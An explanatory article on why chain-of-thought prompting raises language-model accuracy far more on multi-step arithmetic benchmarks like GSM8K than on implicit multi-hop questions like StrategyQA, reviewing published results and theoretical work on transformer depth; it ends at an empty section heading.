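# Why chain-of-thought prompting helps language models more with arithmetic than with implicit multi-hop questions

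## What is being compared when a model is asked to show its steps?

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting has a large language model write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before its final answer. In direct answering, the model gives the final answer at once. Researchers measure what the steps contribute by putting the same test questions to the same model both ways and comparing the scores. The improvement is clearest on arithmetic word problems and usually much smaller on questions such as "Would a pear sink in water?", which depend on facts that the wording leaves out.

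### How a language model produces text

A language model takes tokens, which are words or fragments of words, as input and produces them as output. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, write this as P(w_i | w_<i), the probability of the token in position i given all the tokens before it. A selection rule then picks one token, either by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities or by always taking the most likely token, called greedy decoding. The program appends the chosen token to the input and runs the model again on the longer text. The textbook illustrates this loop with a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The first run gives "Charles" a high probability, the program appends it, and the second run gives "Darwin" a high probability.

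A forward pass is one run of the network, from the input tokens to the probabilities for the next token. The tokens, represented as lists of numbers, go through a stack of layers. Each layer moves information between positions in the text and transforms it, and the last layer's output yields the probabilities. Engineers fix the number of layers when they design the model, so a pass has the same number of sequential operations whether the question is easy or hard. A model that answers a yes/no question directly does so in one pass. If it first writes forty tokens of working, it runs forty passes before the one that produces the answer, and each pass takes in the working written so far.

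### Four ways to ask the same question

A prompt is the text that a user gives the model. It can be the question alone, perhaps with an instruction, or it can begin with worked examples of the same sort of question, called exemplars or shots. A zero-shot prompt has no exemplars, and a few-shot prompt has a handful. Jurafsky and Martin explain that prompting does not update the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It changes only the context and the network activity that the context produces.

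*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced few-shot chain of thought by adding written working to the exemplars in few-shot prompts, which were already common. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) then dropped the exemplars and asked for steps with a single sentence, "Let's think step by step". There are therefore four conditions, since a prompt can be written with or without exemplars and with or without steps. The table shows one problem, adapted from Wei and colleagues, in all four forms.

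| Condition | Prompt | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, direct | A cafeteria has 23 apples. It uses 20 for lunch and buys 6. How many apples are there now? The answer is | 9. |
| Zero-shot, chain of thought | A cafeteria has 23 apples. It uses 20 for lunch and buys 6. How many apples are there now? Let's think step by step. | After lunch, 23 − 20 = 3 apples remain. Then 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. |
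| Few-shot, direct | Roger owns 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many has he now? The answer is 11. A cafeteria has 23 apples. It uses 20 for lunch and buys 6. How many apples are there now? | The answer is 9. |
| Few-shot, chain of thought | Roger owns 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many has he now? Two cans of 3 are 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. A cafeteria has 23 apples. It uses 20 for lunch and buys 6. How many apples are there now? | After lunch, 23 − 20 = 3 apples remain. Then 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. |

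The two few-shot prompts in the table contain the same exemplar and answer, and differ only in the sentence of working. Real few-shot prompts usually contain more than one exemplar.

Before a program can mark a model's final answer, it has to find that answer in the output. This step, called answer extraction, is easier when the model answers directly than when it writes a paragraph of steps. In the zero-shot case, Kojima and colleagues prompted the model twice. The first prompt produced the steps. The second contained the question, the steps and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the program took the first number in the output. If the output was "probably 375 and 376", the program recorded 375. Few-shot prompts don't need the second round because their exemplars all end in a set phrase, which the program can search for in the output. With either method, a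 model can solve a problem correctly and still be marked wrong because the extraction rule misses the answer.

The direct condition also needs checking, because by 2024 many chat models wrote out steps for reasoning problems without being asked, and a "direct" score from such outputs would be a chain-of-thought score. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, guarded against this by tracking how far into each output the answer appeared. They also fitted the extraction rule to each model and dataset to keep unreadable answers rare.

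With the answers marked, the quantity of interest is a subtraction:

CoT gain = accuracy with chain of thought − accuracy with direct answering

Both accuracies must come from the same model and the same test. They should also come from prompts with the same number of exemplars, since setting zero-shot chain of thought against few-shot direct answering would change two things at once. The result is in percentage points. Another way to write it shows what the subtraction can hide. Let N be the number of questions, F the number that the model gets right only with chain of thought, and B the number that it gets right only when it answers directly. Questions with the same outcome both ways cancel, which leaves

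CoT gain = (F − B) / N

If showing steps corrects 30 wrong answers on a test of 100 questions but makes 5 right answers wrong, the gain is 25 percentage points. A gain of zero can mean that the steps changed nothing, or that they made as many answers wrong as they corrected.

A chain of thought also uses more computation than a direct answer, because it takes many more forward passes. Sprague and colleagues argue that a fair comparison would give both methods equal computation, for instance by combining the results of several direct-answer prompts. The plain CoT gain is not corrected for this difference, so it includes both the benefit of writing steps and any benefit from the extra computation.

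### The two tests

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), a paper from OpenAI, introduced GSM8K, the best-known collection of arithmetic word problems. It has roughly 8,500 problems written by people, with about 7,500 for training and 1,319 in the test set that later papers use. Each problem takes two to eight steps, nearly all of them addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and the designers judged that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one.

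In one of their examples, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies each, and 16 people share them equally. How many cookies does each person get? The solution runs:

1. Four batches of 2 dozen make 4 × 2 = 8 dozen.
2. Eight dozen cookies are 8 × 12 = 96 cookies.
3. Each person gets 96 / 16 = 6 cookies.

The text contains almost everything the solver needs: the quantities, and words like "batches" and "equally" that show how the quantities relate. It leaves out only that a dozen is twelve. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that some problems require such background knowledge, like the number of days in a week. So GSM8K tests explicit numeric reasoning, along with a little common knowledge. The solver must still turn the words into the right operations, which Cobbe and colleagues count among the main difficulties.

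StrategyQA is the usual test for the other kind of question. Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, built it because earlier multi-step tests gave the steps away in their wording. "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?" all but dictates a comparison of dates. "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" needs the same comparison, but nothing in the sentence mentions dates. The hidden decomposition is:

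1. When did Aristotle live? In the fourth century BC.
2. When was the laptop invented? In the late twentieth century.
3. Did the laptop exist in Aristotle's lifetime? No.

Steps 1 and 2 are retrieval steps, each of which a short Wikipedia passage can answer. Step 3 is an operation that applies logic to the earlier answers. Some questions need more steps. To decide whether a microwave can melt a Toyota Prius battery, one has to find out what kind of battery the car uses, then what that battery is made of, then the melting point of that material, and then whether a microwave gets hot enough. Each step is a hop, a lookup or inference whose result a later step needs. Questions that need several hops are called multi-hop questions.

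Since "implicit" is hard to define precisely, Geva and colleagues offer a rule of thumb. A question is explicit if its steps can be written using only the words of the question, their inflections and function words such as "of" and "when", and implicit if the steps need new content words, such as "live" and "invented" for the Aristotle question.

Crowd workers wrote the questions under a procedure meant to keep the workers from falling into patterns. For each question, a worker received a term from Wikipedia, such as "silk", with a short description and a required answer, yes or no. The worker then wrote a question about the term with that answer and listed the facts behind it. The procedure also tested each question on two groups of small language models. It rejected the question if at least four of the five ready-made models in the first group answered correctly, or if all three models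 in the second group did. The researchers kept retraining the second group on the questions collected so far. This testing eliminated more than half of the questions. Other workers split the remaining questions into steps, and a further group matched the steps to Wikipedia paragraphs.

The result was 2,780 questions, 2,290 for training and 490 for testing. They average under ten words and about three steps each. Two of the researchers examined 100 of them and judged 81 to be both multi-step and implicit. Experiments on chain of thought commonly leave out the Wikipedia paragraphs and give the model only the question, so it has to rely on facts it learned in training.

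Both tests are multi-step, and the typical StrategyQA question is no longer than many GSM8K problems. They differ in where the steps come from and what a step consists of. They also differ in answer format, which affects how much a score can improve. About 46 percent of StrategyQA's test answers are "yes", so a program that always answered "no" would score about 54 percent. A guessed number on GSM8K is almost always wrong. A model can therefore start near zero on GSM8K and improve by most of the scale, while a model that starts at the level of guessing on StrategyQA can gain at most 46 points.

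### Two meanings of "implicit"

The literature uses "implicit reasoning" in two senses. Geva and colleagues use "implicit" to describe the question. Katz, Geva and Berant (2022) do the same in *Inferring Implicit Relations in Complex Questions with Language Models*, where an implicit reasoning question is one whose text does not mention the steps needed to answer it. A question can be implicit in this sense whether or not the model writes those steps down.

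More recent work on the internals of language models applies the word "implicit" to the model's output. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), gives formal definitions. In explicit reasoning, the model writes a series of steps from the question, then an answer based on both. In implicit reasoning, a series of internal states replaces the written steps, and only the answer appears. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe this as the model taking steps "in its head", meaning during the forward pass. A less ambiguous name is latent reasoning, which leaves "implicit" free to describe questions.

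A question can be implicit or explicit whether or not the model writes out its reasoning. A model that writes out two dates before answering the Aristotle question has used explicit reasoning on an implicit question. If it answers "6" to the cookie problem with no working, the question was explicit and any reasoning was latent. Chain-of-thought prompting changes how much the model writes, not the wording of the test question. A paper on "implicit reasoning" may therefore be about questions like those in StrategyQA, arithmetic without written working, or something else.

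Questions used to study implicit multi-hop reasoning often state the relations that must be combined. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives the pattern "Who is the teacher of the father of A?" If A's father is B and B's teacher is C, the answer is C. The paper treats each relation as a function, so the question has the form r₂(r₁(e)), where e is the person named, r₁ is "father of" and r₂ is "teacher of". B, which appears in neither the question nor the answer, is the bridge entity. Lindsey and colleagues use an example with the same structure, in which the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin and the bridge entity is Texas. "Implicit" in the title by Yao and colleagues means that the steps are not written out. By the rule of thumb from StrategyQA, their questions are explicit. Sprague and colleagues likewise describe MuSiQue,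 a test of multi-hop questions with short free-form answers, as having an explicit multi-hop structure.

An openly composed question like this one states the whole plan (find the father, then find his teacher) but none of the facts. The cookie problem states both the plan and the quantities, while the Aristotle question states neither the plan nor the facts. Researchers can therefore use openly composed questions to remove one difficulty of StrategyQA, finding a plan, while still requiring the model to recall facts.

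## How much does chain of thought add on arithmetic, and how much on implicit multi-hop questions?

When Wei and colleagues introduced the method in 2022, chain of thought raised the scores of their three strongest models by 31 to 43 points on GSM8K. On StrategyQA, the same models' changes ranged from −0.5 to +9.2 points. Two years later, Sprague and colleagues tested 14 newer models, and the scores give an average gain of 52 points on GSM8K and 4 on StrategyQA. This contrast doesn't hold for every arithmetic or multi-hop test, and some of the published gains come from how a program extracted the models' answers.

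### The first results

Wei and colleagues tested five families of models: GPT-3 and Codex from OpenAI, and LaMDA, PaLM and UL2 from Google. The largest model, PaLM 540B, has 540 billion weights. For arithmetic, they wrote eight exemplars with working and used them on every test except AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra test, for which they took four exemplars from its training set. For StrategyQA, they picked training questions at random and wrote the working themselves. In the exemplar about the pear, they wrote that a pear has a density of about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre, less than water, so it would float. The direct prompts were also few-shot.

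The appendix tables give these accuracies for the largest model in four of the families, in percent:

| Model | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, chain of thought | StrategyQA, direct | StrategyQA, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 | 68.6 | 77.8 |
| Codex | 19.7 | 63.1 | 67.1 | 73.2 |
| GPT-3 175B | 15.6 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 65.4 |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5 | 14.3 | 62.4 | 65.4 |

PaLM's StrategyQA score is 77.8 percent in the paper's table but 75.6 percent in its text. The gain is therefore 9.2 or 7.0 points, and either score beats the previous best of 69.4 percent. So the paper that introduced chain-of-thought prompting already showed a clear gain on implicit multi-hop questions for one model and none for another.

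Small models did not benefit on either test. Chain of thought lowered the score of the 8-billion-parameter PaLM by about one point on GSM8K and two on StrategyQA, while the 62-billion-parameter version gained 20 points on GSM8K and 5 on StrategyQA. The smallest GPT-3 model fell from 20.6 to 0.9 percent on StrategyQA. Random guessing would score about 50 percent, so the model can rarely have given a readable yes or no. Wei and colleagues observed that small models often repeated themselves or never arrived at an answer.

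Chain of thought did not improve accuracy on all arithmetic problems. MAWPS, a collection of easier word problems, has a subset called SingleOp whose problems take one operation. PaLM 540B scored 94.1 percent on it with and without chain of thought, and GPT-3 dropped from 90.9 to 88.8 percent with it. On MultiArith, a MAWPS subset whose problems take several steps, chain of thought raised PaLM's score from 42.2 to 94.7 percent and GPT-3's from 33.8 to 91.7. Both models already solved most of the one-step problems by answering directly, so there was little room for improvement.

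Chain of thought also produced large gains on Sports Understanding, a test with no arithmetic and no stated steps. The model must judge whether a sentence is plausible, for example one in which João Moutinho catches a screen pass in the NFC championship. It has to recall that Moutinho plays soccer and that the NFC championship belongs to American football, then notice the mismatch. Chain of thought raised PaLM's score from 80.5 to 95.4 percent, GPT-3's from 69.6 to 82.4 and Codex's from 71.7 to 98.5. Most of these questions can be solved by identifying the two sports and comparing them, and the exemplars show this method. StrategyQA's questions need many different methods, which may be why its exemplars helped less.

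### A 42-point gain that came from the scoring

Kojima and colleagues used the same version of GPT-3, text-davinci-002, for their main zero-shot experiments. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised its GSM8K score from 10.4 to 40.7 percent. Its StrategyQA score rose from 12.7 to 54.8 percent, which looks like an even bigger success.

The gain on yes/no questions came almost entirely from how answers were extracted. A direct score of 12.7 percent is far below guessing, so the program must have failed to find a usable answer in most of the outputs. Kojima and colleagues repeated the experiment with the plainer phrase "The answer is" in place of the phrase they had matched to the answer format. Direct answering then scored 54.3 percent and chain of thought 52.3, a loss of two points. The same change hardly affected GSM8K, where direct answering scored 12.5 and chain of thought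 40.5. On a test that asks whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips, the direct score rose from 12.8 to 53.8, but chain of thought still scored 87.8.

The researchers concluded that zero-shot chain of thought gave no gain on their two commonsense tests, StrategyQA and CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday situations). They added that many of the chains were logically correct, or contained only mistakes a person could understand, even where the score did not rise.

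For StrategyQA, this zero-shot result is weak evidence against chain of thought. With either prompt, the model did no better than if it had always answered "no", yet it scored about 65 when Wei and colleagues included exemplars in the prompt. The zero-shot prompts seem to have drawn out too little of the model's ability on these questions to allow a meaningful comparison.

### What 110 papers reported

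Individual results like these depend on the model and the prompt, so Sprague and colleagues collected comparisons that other researchers had published. They searched all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences, one on machine learning and two on language processing, and found 516 that mentioned chain of thought at least twice. They read those and kept the 110 that compared it with direct answering, using the same model and the same test. These papers contained 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets.

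The researchers left out models specially trained on chains of thought, systems with outside tools, and methods that combine several outputs. They then sorted the tests into 14 categories by the kind of task, without looking at the scores. Three categories stood out:

- symbolic and algorithmic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking the state of an object, with an average gain of 14.2 points;
- mathematics, with 12.3 points;
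- logical reasoning, with 6.9 points.

Average accuracy rose from 45.5 to 56.9 percent across these three categories, but only from 56.1 to 56.8 percent across all the others, which included multi-hop question answering. Sprague and colleagues do not count that 0.7-point gain as a success for chain of thought, given the extra computation.

Some tests outside the three categories also showed large gains, and the researchers looked at the ten most extreme cases. Several contained a symbolic task even though they were categorized as something else. In one spatial test, the model has to determine whether a set of directions leads back to the starting point, which is mainly a matter of counting steps. Others, including a test of how strongly a speaker is committed to a claim, had no such explanation.

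The meta-analysis is better evidence for the order of the categories than for the size of any one gain from CoT. Where a paper tried several prompts, the researchers took the best chain-of-thought score and the best direct score, even if the two prompts had different numbers of exemplars. The meta-analysis also mixes strong and weak models, and easy and hard tests.

### Fourteen models on the same tests

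For a more controlled comparison, Sprague and colleagues ran 14 models on 20 datasets. The models ranged from Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the strongest in 2024. These are the average zero-shot accuracies, in percent:

| Category | Direct | Chain of thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
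| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |

The researchers use "soft reasoning" to describe questions that rely on common sense and ordinary language but need more than a simple inference. Few-shot prompts gave much the same pattern.

The mathematics average understates the effect on word problems, because the category includes GPQA, a multiple-choice science test on which the models averaged about 24 percent both with and without chain of thought. On GSM8K alone, chain of thought raised the average from 32.1 to 84.4 percent. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, went from 18.5 to 85.4 percent. Unreadable answers can't explain gains this large. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest rate of them, at 12.7 percent of its direct answers on GSM8K, but its score rose by 66.5 points.

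Memorised answers can't explain these gains either. GSM8K had been public since 2021, so some of the models may have seen its problems in training. But Sprague and colleagues point out that a model that had memorised an answer could give it without chain of thought, which would make the gain smaller. They also used GSM8K-Hard, which has the same problems with larger numbers. Scores fell both with and without chain of thought, as expected with harder sums, but the average gain was still about 30 points.

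### The equals sign

The 4-point gain in the knowledge category comes largely from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of school and university subjects, and MMLU Pro, a harder version. Both include some mathematics. To predict which questions would benefit from chain of thought, Sprague and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in the questions and in the models' written steps. They found that checking only whether the question or the written steps contained an equals sign worked as well as the whole classifier.

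GPT-4o shows what happens when the MMLU questions are divided this way. Its total gain was 4.2 points. The questions with an equals sign made up 10.3 percent of the test and contributed 2.4 of those points, while the other 89.7 percent contributed 1.8. Dividing each contribution by its share of the questions gives the gain within each group:

- with an equals sign: 2.4 / 0.103 ≈ 23 points
- without one: 1.8 / 0.897 ≈ 2 points

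Chain of thought had a large effect on a small part of MMLU and very little on the rest. The share of the gain that came from questions with an equals sign varied widely between models. It was 94 percent for Llama 3.1 70B, but only 29 percent for Mistral 7B and 10 percent for Llama 2 7B. On MMLU Pro, where equals signs are about four times as common, the share was between 51 and 98 percent.

The equals sign is a rough marker of calculation. A question can fall in the "with" group because the sign appears in the model's output, so the grouping depends partly on how the model solved it. People can therefore use the rule to decide in advance whether to ask for steps only if the sign is already in the question. Still, the rule fits the other results on where the gain came from. The subjects that improved most for the Llama 3.1 models included elementary mathematics, where the 8B model went from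 46.8 to 88.4 percent, and business, whose questions often involve calculations about money.

### StrategyQA did gain

Chain of thought raised StrategyQA scores by an average of 4.3 points, more than on any other test in the commonsense category. The average gain for the whole category was only 0.9 points, pulled down by two of the other four tests, where scores fell by about 1.3 points each. The other four mostly ask for a single everyday judgement, such as which of two ways to do a household job would work, so the category average is a misleading measure of the gain on multi-hop questions.

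Sprague and colleagues also checked which gains were larger than chance would produce, using paired bootstrapping, which redraws a test's questions at random many times and recomputes the gain each time. Testing 14 models on 13 datasets outside mathematics and symbolic reasoning gave 182 comparisons. The usual threshold of 0.05 would have produced about nine false positives, so they divided it by 182, to roughly 0.00027. Fifty-nine comparisons met this stricter threshold, including 26 on MMLU and MMLU Pro and 10 of the 14 on StrategyQA.

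The next table compares the gains on StrategyQA with those on GSM8K and on MuSiQue, the other multi-hop test. It lists the models by their direct score on StrategyQA, from lowest to highest.

| Model | GSM8K gain | StrategyQA direct score | StrategyQA gain | MuSiQue gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +22.7 | 31.2 | +8.3 | +4.0 |
| Qwen 2 7B | +67.2 | 54.8 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| Mistral 7B | +49.0 | 55.8 | +10.3 | +0.1 |
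| Claude 3 Haiku | +66.5 | 65.0 | +8.4 | −1.2 |
| Phi-3 Small | +65.1 | 66.0 | +6.3 | −6.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +64.3 | 66.4 | +7.3 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +66.9 | 68.6 | +5.1 | −2.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +40.3 | 71.4 | +2.6 | −1.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +52.8 | 75.2 | −2.7 | +3.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +33.9 | 76.3 | +3.8 | −3.5 |
| Qwen 2 72B | +54.5 | 76.9 | +4.8 | −12.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +48.6 | 83.8 | +1.5 | +1.8 |
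| GPT-4o mini | +62.3 | 84.5 | −2.3 | +3.1 |
| GPT-4o | +37.0 | 85.5 | −1.0 | +3.4 |
| Average | +52.2 | 68.7 | +4.3 | −1.2 |

On StrategyQA, the models that scored lower when answering directly gained more from writing steps. Mistral 7B went from 55.8 to 66.1 percent, while Llama 3.1 70B only went from 83.8 to 85.3. The seven models with the lowest direct scores gained 7.7 points on average, and the other seven gained 1.0. In 2022, by contrast, PaLM gained most at its largest size. These results are compatible, because a very weak model can't write useful steps and a strong one already answers most of the questions without them.

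Some of the smaller changes are less reliable than they look. The program could not read 11.7 percent of Gemma 2 9B's direct answers on StrategyQA, against 0.3 percent of its chain-of-thought answers. If it marked the unreadable ones wrong, that alone could account for the model's gain of 7.3 points. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, 2.1 percent of the chain-of-thought answers were unreadable and none of the direct ones were, which may explain most of its loss. Llama 2 7B scored below 40 percent with both methods on yes/no questions, so its gain is weak evidence of better reasoning. But Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B had few unreadable answers with either method and still gained between 5 and 10 points.

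StrategyQA's smaller room for improvement explains only part of the difference. On GSM8K, chain of thought removed about three quarters of the errors that the models made when they answered directly, after subtracting the new errors it introduced. On StrategyQA it removed about one seventh. (Lucky guesses on yes/no questions distort this comparison somewhat.)

Another exception was MuSR, a set of long story problems in the soft-reasoning category, on which six models improved significantly. In its murder mysteries, the model must work out which suspect had a motive, the means and an opportunity, using clues that often need common sense to interpret. With chain of thought, GPT-4o rose from 70.8 to 87.6 percent on these mysteries and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 70.4 to 85.2. But ten of the 14 models did worse with chain of thought on MuSR's problems about assigning people to tasks. The 2-point average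 for soft reasoning includes both kinds of problem.

### Multi-hop questions that state their steps

If finding the plan were the only obstacle on StrategyQA, chain of thought should help more on MuSiQue, whose questions supply the plan by explicitly linking one relation to the next. But the models averaged 63.5 percent on MuSiQue with direct answers and 62.4 percent with chain of thought. Six models improved and eight got worse. Qwen 2 72B had the largest loss, which accounts for most of the drop in the average, so the results are best read as showing no overall difference.

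How relevant this result is to multi-hop reasoning depends on whether the prompt included the passages that contain the facts. The direct scores suggest that it did. Even Llama 2 7B, the weakest of the models, got 36 percent of the questions right without written steps, which would be surprising for a small model that had to recall every fact from memory and had no answer choices to guess from. With the passages in the prompt, MuSiQue would mainly test whether a model can find and link facts in a text, and the result would not show whether written steps help a model recall facts one at a time.

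A newer benchmark, introduced in *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to that question. It links facts into chains, in which the answer to each question leads to the next, and combines each chain into a single question of three or six hops. One example is, in effect, "When did the Russian scientist who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year Putin first became president of Russia die?" The solver needs the year (2000), the scientist (Alferov) and the year of his death (2019). As in MuSiQue, the wording of each question gives the steps needed to answer it, but in the main experiments the models had to supply the facts themselves.

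The researchers compared prompts on 300 of the questions. They tested two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao-1.5-pro, and two American ones, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They wrote the prompts in Chinese and in English, with and without a worked example. Each cell in the table gives the two models' average accuracy, first with direct answering and then with chain of thought.

| Prompt | Chinese models | American models |
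|---|---|---|
| Chinese, no example | 62.5 → 65.5 | 57.5 → 60.5 |
| Chinese, with example | 62.0 → 65.5 | 59.5 → 61.0 |
| English, no example | 64.5 → 61.0 | 60.0 → 61.5 |
| English, with example | 61.5 → 63.5 | 56.0 → 60.5 |

Chain of thought scored 1.5 to 4.5 points higher than direct prompting in seven of the eight comparisons. In the eighth, which used Chinese models and English prompts without an example, it scored 3.5 points lower. You and colleagues describe the improvements from chain of thought as more substantial than the effects of prompt language or examples, which seems generous. A difference of 3 points is 18 answers out of 600, so chance could explain several of the individual results. The best chain-of-thought prompt beat the best direct prompt by 1 point for the Chinese models and 1.5 for the American ones. Gains in seven of eight comparisons do suggest a small real benefit,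 though the comparisons are not independent because they reuse the same questions and models.

Differences on the same benchmark were much larger when the researchers switched on a model's "thinking" mode, in which it writes the long chain of thought it was trained to write. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on single-hop questions stayed about the same, at 46.2 percent without thinking and 45.4 percent with it. Its accuracy rose from 41.4 to 46.9 percent on three-hop questions and from 21.9 to 40.4 percent on six-hop questions. These results show that a longer chain of thought can improve accuracy a lot on questions with enough hops, but they don't measure a CoT gain in the sense used here, because the model may write a short chain even with thinking switched off.

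### Restating the claim

Chain of thought helps with arithmetic when the problems take several steps, the model can write coherent working, and it doesn't already get nearly everything right. The gain is then usually tens of points. Chain of thought doesn't help with one-step problems that a large model can already do.

On StrategyQA, a test of implicit multi-hop questions, chain of thought has improved the scores of most models tested since 2022, apart from the very small ones, typically by a few points and occasionally by about ten. It did not help GPT-3 in 2022 or GPT-4o in 2024. It is accurate to say that chain of thought helps much less on StrategyQA than on multi-step arithmetic, as long as one names the model and the prompt.

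It is harder to attribute the small gain to implicit steps, because GSM8K and StrategyQA also differ in answer format, in how much a model has to recall, and in how well models do without any working. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 papers, similarly warns about comparing progress across kinds of reasoning, since a gain may come from the structure of one benchmark. The results here support that warning. Chain-of-thought prompts added little or nothing on MuSiQue and the Chinese benchmark, which state their steps, but added 15 points with PaLM on Sports Understanding, which leaves its steps out.

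Most of the tests with large gains, including word problems, coin flips and murder mysteries, also require the solver to produce several intermediate results and keep track of them. Sprague and colleagues argue from a separate experiment that chain of thought helps mainly with carrying out such steps, and less with planning them. Sports Understanding, which requires recalling two facts and comparing them, does not fit that explanation well.

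## Why does writing out the steps help so much with calculation?

Most operations in a multi-step calculation need the result of an earlier one, but a forward pass can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence. A model that writes down a result can start the next operation in a new pass, with that result in its input. Theorems about idealised language models support this explanation, as do experiments that change what a model writes before it answers. However, some results suggest that a shortage of layers is not the only obstacle to answering directly.

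### One problem, worked both ways

In a problem adapted from GSM8K, Nissa hires 60 people to play elves. A third quit, then 10 more quit, and she divides the rest into teams of five. How many teams are there?

1. 60 / 3 = 20 elves quit first.
2. 60 − 20 = 40 elves remain.
3. 40 − 10 = 30 elves remain after the others quit.
4. 30 / 5 = 6 teams.

Every line uses the result of the line before, so the solution has four dependent operations. A model that answers directly has to complete all four before it produces its first token, the "6". If, for illustration, each operation takes eight layers, all four take 32, and a model with 24 layers can finish only three.

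No chain of operations inside the network can be longer than the stack of layers, however long the question is. Later positions in the text can use what earlier positions have computed, but each layer can read only the output of the layer below it. If the network computes the 20 in layer 8 at one position, only layers 9 and above can use it at later positions.

Once the model has written "20", that number enters the next pass at the first layer, and the model can use all 24 layers to compute 60 − 20. No pass has to do more than one of the four operations. If the written solution takes forty tokens, the longest possible chain of operations runs through about 40 × 24 = 960 layers instead of 24. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, call this the model's "effective depth", and it grows in proportion to the length of the chain of thought.

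Counting operations can overstate the depth that a problem needs. In another problem, Stephen's groceries cost $40, and he pays a 25 percent fee, $3 for delivery and a $4 tip. That also takes four operations, since 25 percent of 40 is 10 and three additions bring the total to 50, 53 and then 57. But a network could add the 3 and the 4 while it works out the percentage, which leaves a chain of three steps. The elves problem can be shortened too, since losing a third of the elves is the same as multiplying their number by two thirds. The limit on a forward pass therefore applies to the shortest chain that any rearrangement allows. Feng and colleagues stress that the length of that chain, rather than the total amount of work, makes their arithmetic tasks hard.

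### What the theorems prove

Feng and colleagues studied the transformer, the network design behind most large language models, on two tasks: evaluating an expression with brackets and the four basic operations, and solving a set of linear equations. They used whole numbers modulo a prime, which wrap round like the hours on a clock, so that each number could be a single token.

Their negative result concerns answering directly, in one pass. If the number of layers is fixed and the network's width (how many numbers it holds for each token) grows as n², n¹⁰ or any other fixed power of the expression's length n, then at some length no such network can evaluate every expression correctly. The same holds for solving linear equations as the number of variables grows.

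The proof assumes log precision, meaning that each number inside the network has a number of bits proportional to log n, and it assumes that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of gates, including gates that count their inputs. Circuits for NC¹ have only simple two-input gates, but their depth can grow with log n. A log-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, and both arithmetic tasks are at least as hard as any problem in NC¹. If such a transformer could do either task at every length, the two classes would be the same, which Feng and colleagues say most experts regard as impossible.

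With written steps, the same tasks need only a small network. Feng and colleagues constructed a transformer with five layers that evaluates expressions by rewriting them one operation at a time:

(2 + 3) × 2 − 4 = 5 × 2 − 4 = 10 − 4 = 6

The network stays the same size for longer expressions, though its weights may take larger values. Four layers are enough for linear equations, where the written steps eliminate one variable at a time.

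How many steps does a model have to write? Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens that it may produce before answering:

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems that need memory proportional to log n |
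| About n | Any task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do in one reading of the input, and some others |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Keeping track of five cups through a long list of swaps is an example for the third row. A machine with one state for each arrangement of the cups can do this, and a transformer can do the same by writing the new arrangement after each swap. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do it in one pass for lists of every length. A logarithmic number of steps adds little, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a concrete problem on which it would help. A chain of thought therefore has to grow with the problem to be of much use.

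In the central construction, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, by writing one token for each step. The construction requires some idealised features, such as attention split equally among the selected tokens, and a slight change to how the layers rescale their inputs. The upper limits in the table hold without these features.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives a similar result for networks whose internal numbers have a fixed number of bits. Without written steps, these networks can solve only problems in AC⁰, a class smaller than TC⁰ because its circuits have no counting gates. With T written steps, they can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), some of these problems would otherwise need a number of layers proportional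 to T. In the 2024 paper's experiments, chain of thought greatly raised accuracy on tasks that are hard to do in parallel, such as composing permutations (the general form of the cup problem) and squaring a number repeatedly. It helped especially in transformers with few layers, as one would expect if depth was the obstacle.

### What trained models do

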